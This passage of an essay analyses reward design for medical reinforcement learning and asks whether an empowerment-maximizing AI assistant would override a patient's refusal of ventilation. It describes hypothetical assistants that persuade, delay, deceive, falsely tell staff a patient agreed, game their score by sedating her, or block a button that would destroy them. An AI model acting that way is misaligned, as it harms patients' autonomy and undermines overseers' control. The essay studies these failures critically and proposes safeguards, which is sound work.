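In OVISS, these patients might explain part of the association between following the rule and survival. Doctors are unlikely to add vasopressin after a patient or family has decided against more treatment. Since the rule recommends vasopressin for most patients, many of these cases would count as not following it, and the patients would usually die. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculate that a hidden factor would have to raise both mortality and the likelihood of following the rule by more than 45% to explain the whole association. A decision to stop treatment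 raises mortality by far more than that. It makes following the rule less likely, not more, but this would still bias the comparison in the rule's favour. The size of the bias depends on how many such patients there were.

Researchers can leave out patients who received comfort care if the records identify them. That would correct the comparison between doses, but the algorithm would then have no examples of patients for whom comfort care was the right choice. Doctors would still have to recognize such patients themselves and ignore the algorithm's advice.

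### What happens when relief is the only reward?

The opposite design rewards comfort and ignores survival. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (Romero-Hernández and Camara, 2026) compared it with a design that rewards both, using data from 47,144 intensive-care stays by 30,087 adults at a Boston hospital. The algorithms recommended hourly doses of opioids and three kinds of sedative: propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine.

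With the weight on pain set to 1, the total reward for a stay is:

reward = −(average reported pain, from 0 to 1) − m × (1 if the patient dies, 0 if not)

Deaths count if they occur in hospital or within 30 days of discharge. The weight on death, m, is 0 for the pain-only algorithm and 10 for the joint algorithm, so in the joint algorithm preventing one death is worth ten times as much as relieving the worst possible pain throughout a patient's stay. The formula averages pain over the stay, so a month of severe pain counts no more than a day of it.

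The researchers then measured how closely doctors' doses matched each algorithm's recommendations. Closer agreement with the pain-only algorithm was associated with more deaths (correlation 0.119), while closer agreement with the joint algorithm was associated with fewer (correlation −0.316). Closer agreement with either algorithm was associated with less pain.

The two algorithms differed mainly in how they treated patients with several other illnesses. As the number and severity of these illnesses rose, the pain-only algorithm recommended more opioids and less propofol than the doctors had given, while the joint algorithm did the reverse. Neither was given diagnoses, so both must have picked up signs of these illnesses from measurements such as blood pressure and laboratory results.

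A pain-only reward is dangerous because a patient who dies without pain gets the highest possible score, 0, while one who recovers fully after a painful week scores less. The reward therefore does not penalize a dose that prevents pain by killing the patient. In this study, a separate term in the training kept the algorithm's recommendations close to doctors' usual doses, which reduced the danger but did not remove it.

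The correlations are weaker evidence because they are small and, as Romero-Hernández and Camara acknowledge, sicker patients receive different drugs. Comfort care could produce a similar pattern. A dying patient may receive generous doses of opioids, report little pain and die soon afterwards, as her doctors and family expect. Her treatment would probably match the pain-only algorithm's recommendations, and her death would make that algorithm look harmful. The study doesn't mention excluding patients who received comfort care.

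Agreement with the joint algorithm was more strongly associated with low pain than agreement with the pain-only algorithm, which is another reason for caution. If these correlations measured the effects of following each algorithm, the one trained only to reduce pain should have had the stronger association with low pain. Differences between the patients probably explain some of the results.

The joint reward can't represent a state worse than dead, because the researchers required m to be greater than 1 so that no reduction in pain could make up for a death. This requirement is a reasonable choice for most intensive-care patients, whose pain will end if they recover, but a poor one for someone who expects to be in pain for the rest of her life.

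### Rewards from discharge summaries

Researchers can try to infer the weights from what doctors write about their patients instead of choosing the weights themselves. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) did this for 25,370 intensive-care stays in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*. They used a large language model to score the course of each patient's illness from 1 to 5, based on the discharge summary. Three clinicians also scored 150 of the summaries, and the model's scores agreed with theirs about as well as the clinicians' scores agreed with one another.

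The researchers then compared patients in pairs and looked for a reward function that would give a higher total to the patient with the better score. In the basic version of their formula, the probability that patient i did better than patient j is:

P = exp(Rᵢ) ÷ [exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)]

R is the patient's total reward over all the steps. The probability is 50% if two totals are equal and 73% if they differ by 1. Training adjusts the reward for each state and dose until these probabilities fit the scores. It gives more weight to pairs that differ greatly and to summaries that contain a lot of information about sepsis. This produces a reward at every step instead of only at the end.

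An algorithm trained with this reward was compared with one trained only on survival by measuring how far each one's recommended doses were from the doses doctors gave. The table shows how outcomes changed with each standard deviation increase in that distance, adjusted for how ill patients were at the start.

| Outcome | Reward from summaries | Survival-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of death in hospital | 1.62 times as high | 1.65 times as high |
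| Days without organ support in the first week | 0.84 fewer | 0.62 fewer |
| Time until shock resolved | 7.8 hours longer | 5.1 hours longer |

Agreement with either algorithm had about the same association with mortality, but agreement with the summary-based algorithm was more strongly associated with a quick recovery. The pattern was similar among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, though the difference in days without support was smaller. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants an algorithm to consider more than survival, but Tan and colleagues didn't show that their algorithm caused faster recovery. It tended to recommend low doses for less severely ill patients, so large differences between its recommendations and the actual treatment may partly reflect patients deteriorating and needing more treatment.

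The scale used to set the reward still scores every death lower than any survival. The next table compares this scale with a separate score from 0 to 7, based on where patients went after leaving hospital, which the researchers used to judge the results.

| Outcome | Score used for training | Discharge score |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden or early death | 1 | 0 |
| Expected death after a long decline | 2 | 0 |
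| Discharge to hospice | 3 | 0 |
| New ventilator dependence, discharge to long-term acute care | 3 | 2 |
| Partial recovery, discharge to rehabilitation | 4 | 5 |
| Good recovery, discharge home | 5 | 7 |

The woman with lung disease gets a training score of 3 whether she leaves hospital for hospice care or leaves dependent on a ventilator. The discharge score ranks leaving on a ventilator above hospice and ranks hospice equal to death, because the researchers grouped outcomes that offered little chance of meaningful recovery. If she stops ventilation and dies in hospital, her training score can be no higher than 2, even if she clearly asked for this and her death is peaceful.

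Another measure, days without organ support, counts the days in the first week when a patient is alive without a ventilator, a kidney machine or vasopressors. A week on a ventilator scores 0, the same as being dead all week. If the woman stopped ventilation and lived for two more days without support, she would score 2, so her refusal would count as an improvement under this measure but a failure under survival. In effect, the measure gives a quality weight of 0 to each day on support and 1 to each day alive without it.

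Discharge summaries may contain much that laboratory results miss, but doctors write them, so a reward learned from them will reflect doctors' views of a good outcome. For example, a summary can record that a patient left hospital on dialysis and omit whether she minds. The language model was also instructed to judge as an expert in intensive care.

### Should survival be part of the reward at all?

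Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) argue in *MEDR* that survival should not be the main reward. Rewarding survival can give credit to the wrong doses, because a strong patient may survive bad treatment and a very ill one may die despite excellent treatment. They also reject counting deaths long after discharge. An algorithm penalized for a death 60 days later might wrongly learn that stabilizing the patient and sending her home was a mistake.

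Their method, medR, gives each state a score, Φ, for how close the patient's measurements are to healthy values and how recent those measurements are. The reward at each step is:

reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) − λ × cost of the dose

If γ is 1, the scores of the intermediate states cancel out, and the total reward is the patient's final score minus her starting score, minus a penalty for all the doses. The parameter λ sets the weight of that penalty. If two treatments produce the same improvement, the one that uses more drugs gets a lower reward. The penalty partly accounts for treatment burden, but it measures the amount of treatment and not how the patient feels.

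A language model chooses the measurements and writes several candidate reward functions. Deaths don't count directly in the reward, but they influence its design. The researchers tell the model how strongly each measurement correlates with mortality, and they prefer candidates that give higher total rewards to patients who survived with stable organ function. They also consider how well each candidate handles outdated measurements and unnecessary treatment.

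For sepsis, the resulting algorithm agreed with the doctors of surviving patients at 27.7% of steps, compared with 25.4% for an algorithm trained only on survival. For dialysis doses, agreement was 66% compared with 51%, though these figures varied widely between runs. It also achieved higher estimated rewards in all three tasks that Xu and colleagues tested. These results don't establish that medR would help patients more, because survivors' doctors may have chosen poor doses and the reward used to estimate performance came from another language model.

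The argument about noise is convincing, but removing death from the reward doesn't make the algorithm neutral about comfort care. A dying patient's blood pressure and oxygen levels usually fall, which lowers her score. A sedated patient with steady measurements can score well whether or not she would want to be kept alive. Xu and colleagues list exclusions for missing data and short stays, but none for patients whose treatment was withdrawn.

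### Whose trade-off does the reward contain?

Zhao's September 2026 review, *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, treats the choice of reward as a value judgment as well as a technical problem. Combining several outcomes requires weights, which express opinions about which outcomes matter and when. Zhao recommends that researchers document who chose the weights and test how the results change with different ones. If a small change in the weights produces a very different treatment policy, the researchers haven't yet specified what they want. Zhao also warns that a high score on historical data isn't evidence that an algorithm will improve care.

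None of the systems from Raghu, Kalimouttou, Tan, Xu, or Romero-Hernández and Camara uses information about how the patient weighs length of life against quality of life. Their inputs are mostly measurements, test results and treatments. The sedation algorithms also use reports of pain, but not how much risk the patient would accept to relieve it.

The joint sedation reward shows how such an input could work. Developers could train algorithms with several values of m, rather than 10 for everyone, and let each patient choose between them after a doctor explains the consequences. With m at 10, an algorithm would select treatment that left the patient in the worst pain throughout the stay if it reduced the risk of death by more than 10 percentage points, while with m at 2 the reduction would have to be more than 50 points. A patient who would rather die than survive in the worst pain would need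 a value below 1, which the researchers ruled out.

This would still be a crude way to record what a patient wants, because she may accept a week of pain if she then recovers but refuse a year of pain with no recovery. She may also refuse a treatment for reasons unrelated to pain.

Zhao recommends against enforcing absolute clinical limits through large negative rewards alone, because an algorithm can trade them against other gains. A patient's refusal of treatment is a good candidate for such a limit. Suppose survival is worth +100, death −100, and overriding a refusal −50. Overriding the patient's refusal would then increase the expected reward whenever it raised her chance of survival by more than 25 percentage points. Designers can avoid this by removing any treatment she refuses from the available actions.

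## Would an empowerment assistant press treatment that a patient refuses?

The algorithms for intensive care recommend doses to doctors. An empowerment assistant would deal directly with the patient, and if she refused treatment, it could respond more or less forcefully.

| Response | What the assistant might do for the woman with lung disease |
|---|---|
| Inform | Tell her that people on ventilators often come to value their lives more than they expected |
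| Persuade | Choose facts, tone and timing that make her more likely to accept |
| Delay | Keep asking her to confirm her refusal |
| Withhold help | Fail to arrange her journey home |
| Override | Tell the staff that she has agreed, or keep a ventilator running against her wishes |

An assistant can respect her refusal while informing her, but not while overriding her. Whether the other three respect it depends on how far the assistant takes them. A good doctor might also ask whether she is sure, but if repeated questions keep her in hospital for two weeks, she loses an eighth of her four months at home. An assistant on a tablet can do little more than talk to her, while one with access to hospital records or equipment could override her.

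### Before and after the decision

The following calculation is not a published result. It applies the definitions in the papers on empowerment to the example patient.

Suppose the hospital could ventilate her even if she refused. She could then bring about 4 outcomes, or 2 bits. Being able to refuse adds a fifth outcome, going home, which gives her log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. An assistant that scores only her power at that moment would therefore protect her right to refuse. This count is conservative because it treats going home as one outcome. Counting all 16 outcomes at home would give her 20 in total, or 4.32 bits.

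Such an assistant would also have a reason to make sure staff honour her refusal. Suppose she ends up in one of the four ventilator situations at random whenever they ignore it. The right to refuse then adds 0.32 bits if they always honour it, 0.20 bits if they honour it nine times in ten, and only 0.02 bits if they honour it half the time.

The result changes when the assistant also counts her empowerment in later months. Refusing reduces her total from 48 bit-months to 16, a loss of 32, and her empowerment is 0 after four months. Having the choice adds 0.32 bits in the month when she decides. An assistant that maximizes her expected total empowerment would therefore leave her the choice only if her chance of refusing were below about 1%.

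The assistant has slightly more reason to leave her the choice if she can have the ventilator withdrawn in any later month. She then keeps the fifth outcome throughout, which adds 24 × 0.32 = 7.7 bit-months if she never uses it. The assistant would accept a probability of almost 20% that she refuses at the start. The 2026 formula from Heitzig and Potham is stricter. With the settings used earlier and death counted in every month, a single opportunity to refuse lowers her penalty by 0.05, but refusing raises it by about 14, so the probability that she refuses would have to be below roughly 0.35%.

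On all of these long-term scores, the right to refuse is worth protecting only if the patient probably won't use it. About three in four people in Fried and colleagues' study would refuse treatment that left them with severe functional impairment, so an assistant that knew nothing else about the woman could expect her to refuse. Once she has said no, the chance that she would use the right is close to 100%.

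Effective empowerment, the variant in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, creates another problem because it depends on what a person actually does. If a patient is equally likely to accept or refuse treatment, the choice is worth 1 bit. If she refuses 99% of the time, it is worth 0.08 bits, and if she is certain to refuse, it is worth nothing. The firmer her decision, the less her freedom to act on it adds to the measure. An assistant trained on many patients might still treat the choice as open, since some of them accept.

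### A copilot that kept hovering

An early experiment produced a similar conflict in a computer game. Du and colleagues used Lunar Lander, in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land between two flags. A copilot program could replace the player's commands with its own. It couldn't see the flags, but it had a record of the player's last 20 commands. Its reward had two parts:

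reward = reward for landing + c × empowerment

True empowerment takes too long to calculate during a game, so the researchers simulated ten random flights from the lander's current position and measured how much the end points varied.

With c set to 0.001, the copilot helped people land more often. Twenty people each played 50 games with this copilot and 50 with one that had no empowerment term. They landed successfully in 33% of games with the empowerment copilot and 17% with the other. The empowerment copilot slowed and steadied the craft, which made it easier to steer. Players didn't complain more about the empowerment copilot overriding useful commands. They rated this problem 4.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.35 for the other copilot, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

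When c was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. Du and colleagues report that this could prevent landing altogether, but they don't say how often it did. The copilot probably hovered because random flights that start in the air end in many different places, while a craft on the ground has almost nowhere to go. Landing, which the player wanted, would have given up those options.

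To leave the player some freedom, the copilot changed a command only if the command scored worse than the best available one by more than a set margin. Such a margin allows small departures from the assistant's plan, but it gives little protection to a choice that scores very badly, as the woman's refusal does on a long-term measure.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* criticizes this way of estimating empowerment because it doesn't necessarily help people reach the goals they want. Effective empowerment might reduce the hovering, since a pilot who steers towards different sites has a real influence on where the craft ends up. But the pilot still has no further choices after landing, so a measure that adds up influence over time could still favour staying in the air. The later tests used a grid and a cooking game, not the lander, so they don't show whether the change would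 prevent hovering.

Other simulations have shown that helping one person can harm another. In one test in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), a box trapped a bystander in a corner from the start. The assistant left it there because moving it never helped the user. In a hospital, if the assistant served the woman's daughter rather than the woman herself, the woman would be the bystander, and her loss of control would count only if it affected her daughter.

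### Would it ask again or stand in her way?

Heitzig and Potham predict that their assistant would sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying an order, but would eventually obey.

They show this with a small model. A person wants one of two actions but gives the wrong order with probability ε. The assistant acts after k matching orders in a row, and if one of them doesn't match, the person starts again. The assistant chooses k to maximize the chance that it does what she meant, with a deduction for delay:

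score = γᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ ÷ [1 − γᵏ(1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ)]

With γ at 0.99 and ε at 10%, the score is 0.891 for a single order, 0.964 for two matching orders and 0.958 for three. The assistant therefore asks for confirmation once, which reduces the share of wrong actions from 10% to about 1.2%.

A doctor might reasonably treat a refusal the same way. But in the model, the person's power after the decision has no weight, and either order she can give ends the game, whereas the woman's two choices lead to very different lengths of life. Heitzig and Potham argue that the assistant must obey in the end because otherwise the person couldn't attain her goal at all. That is a good reason when the goal is all she stands to lose. In the sum above, though, she loses 0.32 bits if she can't choose to go home, and 32 bit-months if she does go home.

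The second prediction, mentioned earlier, is that the assistant would provide the means of self-harm only if it expected the person not to use them. The calculation for the woman's refusal has the same structure, because having the option to refuse adds a little power now and using it removes much more later. So if the assistant counts later months, this prediction fits her case better than the first.

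However, the second prediction is only a conjecture, and it concerns something the assistant provides. The woman may not need the assistant, since her doctors can send her home themselves. To stop her, the assistant would have to persuade her or interfere with the staff, and the conjecture doesn't cover either.

She might also want to get rid of the assistant. In another of their models, the assistant usually lets a person pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because destruction would end its help permanently. It may also block the pause button if the person would lose too much power without its help. A patient who relied on the assistant to speak or move could therefore find it especially hard to dismiss.

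### Would a well-designed system prevent suicide?

Jacob Cannell defends empowerment as a goal for very capable AI in his essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). He argues that the best plans for almost any long-term aim share many elements, such as staying alive and gaining knowledge and resources. A system that empowered people would therefore serve their long-term aims without having to know those aims. He accepts that empowerment leaves out some short-term goods, including many pleasures, and suggests that the system learn about those from people.

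In the online discussion of the essay, one reader imagined living a rich life for 500 years and then deciding to stop living. Cannell replied that a system devoted solely to this person's empowerment would never want them to give up, though they might be powerful enough by then to ignore it. The reader thought the system would already have failed if a person had to overpower it or negotiate with it for something they might validly want.

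Another reader pointed out that people often choose to have less power for a while, as when tourists board a submarine or protesters let someone tie them to a tree. They want to be able to commit themselves to a decision and its consequences. Cannell answered that many such choices exchange one kind of power for another. The tourists, for example, give up money and get knowledge and a story to tell their friends. This answer is fair for the tourists, but the woman gets no other kind of power in return for the 20 months she gives up.

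The same reader cited the hovering lander, and Cannell attributed the hovering to the shortness of the game. He argued that if the craft had limited fuel and the pilot could live on for years after landing, landing would best preserve power. This is plausible for the pilot, but looking further ahead makes the problem worse for the woman, because she won't live long enough at home to regain the power she gives up.

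Cannell also argued that any fully successful AI system would prevent suicide, so he saw it as a point in empowerment's favour that it leads to the same result. His example is Bob, a happy man who becomes suicidal after a cosmic ray causes a benign tumour in his brain. Before the accident, Bob would have wanted someone to intervene. Afterwards, he would probably rather lose the tumour's effects than die. Cannell thinks suffering causes suicidal thinking, and that nearly everyone would choose to end the suffering and stay alive if they could.

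This is convincing about Bob because treating his tumour would remove the cause of his suffering. Suppose instead that the tumour were untreatable and made every waking hour distressing. His earlier self could no longer choose a healthy future for him, and might not want his life prolonged. The woman's case is closer to this one, because the ventilator would give her more time but wouldn't relieve her distress. Her earlier self might well have agreed with her refusal, as most of the older Americans in Skolarus and colleagues' study would have.

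Cannell's other arguments have the same limitation. He suggests that a system could satisfy both the happy and the suicidal possible versions of Bob by making happy futures more likely and suicidal ones less likely. A hospital could do this for the woman only if it could relieve her distress. He also expects people who can foresee and control more of the future to care more about the long term. But if the woman could foresee her future perfectly, she would expect 24 months of distress. Finally, he points out that most people don't want others to kill themselves, but that preference doesn't obviously extend to others refusing a ventilator.

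His argument does support looking for suffering that someone can relieve. If the woman is depressed, in untreated pain or afraid of exhausting her daughter, her doctors should try to help, and she may then decide differently. The argument also supports waiting when recovery is likely enough. But Cannell's concession about short-term goods matters more in her case. She has two years at most, so much of her decision is about how the near future will feel, and he accepts that empowerment is a poor guide to that.

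Another reply, printed below *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, objects that people want to have fun and not to suffer as ends in themselves. An AI system that pursued empowerment would then pursue different goals for people than they have for themselves. Cannell thinks many human drives evolved because they tended to increase power. Even if he is right, people can still care about the feelings themselves. For example, a patient can want pain relief for its own sake, even though pain may have evolved to protect the body.

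### Adding a term for experience

One remedy is to add the patient's quality of life to the score. With the woman's earlier figures, comfort care scores higher once a QALY counts for more than 80 bit-months.

The assistant would then need an accurate weight for each patient. If it gave life on a ventilator a weight of −0.1 for everyone, it would press comfort care on a patient who badly wanted to stay alive. It would also have to learn about a patient's feelings from what she said or from signs such as her heart rate. It could then raise its score without helping her, for example by giving her a sedative that might make her look calm or by asking a leading question that might produce a cheerful answer.

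### A binding rule

Designers could instead remove refused treatments from the assistant's available actions, as they could with a treatment algorithm. Nobody would then have to estimate the patient's quality of life.

This rule takes effect only after she refuses, so the assistant could follow it and still avoid the subject, or suggest talking later, when she might be too drowsy to decide. If her chance of refusing were 90%, preventing the refusal would be worth about 29 bit-months. Hospitals already give some patients unwanted treatment because nobody asks them in time. A useful rule would also require the assistant to tell her early that she can refuse, and to pass on her answer accurately.

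The drawback is that the assistant would honour some refusals based on a mistake. Asking once for confirmation would catch a slip of the tongue, but not a misunderstanding that leads the patient to give the same answer twice. Someone other than the assistant should also judge whether she is competent to refuse, because an assistant that scores her future power would have an incentive to find that she isn't.

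Patients would also need better controls. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examined 695 documented incidents and found that few interfaces offered the controls users needed between full delegation and switching the agent off. The woman might want the assistant to keep calling the nurse for her but not mention the ventilator again unless she asks.

### Learning what she wants

Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle way between ignoring people's goals and relying on them completely. Their assistant would start out knowing nothing about the person's goals and gradually learn which ones are likely. It would give the likely goals more weight when calculating her power.

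Suppose the woman has five possible goals, one for each of the four ventilator outcomes and one for going home. If all five are equally likely, forced ventilation leaves an 80% chance that she can attain her actual goal. After she says she wants to go home, the assistant might put the probability of that goal at 92% and each of the others at 2%. Forced ventilation would then leave only an 8% chance. The value of being able to refuse rises from 0.32 to 3.64 bits.

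That would still be less than the 32 bit-months she loses by refusing if the assistant continued to score her death as a complete loss of power. But Heitzig and Potham define a goal as a set of states of the world. If her goal is to die at home in comfort, the assistant could count it as attained when she does.

An assistant that infers the woman's goal may get it wrong. In the grid experiments, assistants that inferred goals sometimes blocked the place the person wanted to reach, and even close relatives are often wrong about what patients want. The woman can tell the assistant what she wants, but she may later change her mind, so designers would have to decide how quickly it learns and forgets. It would keep reopening the question if it forgot her refusal too quickly, and it might miss a real change of mind if it learned too slowly.

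Learning one person's goal doesn't protect anyone else, either. In one simulation in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, the assistant could freeze a bystander. An assistant that tried to infer the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as interference, so it had a reason to freeze the bystander. An assistant that maximized the user's empowerment had less reason to do so, because its model had the bystander moving at random.

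### A limit on persuasion

A rule against overriding refusals would still let the assistant talk the patient out of refusing. Cannell's essay describes "using some clever words to influence humans towards greater future empowerment" as an easy gain for an AI system. The woman's figures are consistent with this, since each percentage point by which the assistant lowers her chance of refusing is worth 0.32 bit-months, about as much as having the choice at all.

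Persuasion might also involve deception. Heitzig and Potham say that their assistant might give people false beliefs about one another's behaviour if accurate beliefs would make them less able to attain their goals. For instance, it might tell the woman that her daughter is looking forward to caring for her, when the daughter is already exhausted. Heitzig and Potham propose a penalty for differences between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the assistant's model predicts.

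Such a penalty would discourage this lie, but the assistant could still mislead her with true statements. It might tell her every day about people who are glad they accepted a ventilator and never mention those who wouldn't choose it again. A stricter limit would allow it only to answer questions, correct factual errors and explain the evidence on both sides once, without recommending either treatment.

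Some patients would lose useful advice. A woman who refused because of an unfounded fear might benefit from someone arguing with her for longer. Her doctors and her daughter can still do that, and she can ask them to stop or leave the room. The limit would do more harm to a patient who has nobody else to talk to.

### Tests in medical decisions

None of the experiments described so far with empowerment assistants involved a medical decision. The experiments used simulated grids, a lander, a cooking game and a programming tool, and Heitzig and Potham analysed small mathematical models. Du and colleagues mention elder care and prosthetics as possible uses, but say that safety procedures and strict certification would have to come first.

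Researchers could begin with simulated patients and give the same refusal to several versions of an assistant that differ only in how many months ahead they count. With the woman's numbers, comfort care gives more total bits than ventilation over any period shorter than eight months, and fewer over any longer period. If the calculation is right, versions that count less than eight months ahead should help her go home, and those that count further ahead should start to obstruct her. The researchers could then add each remedy and check whether the obstruction stops or takes a less obvious form, such as never telling her that she can refuse.
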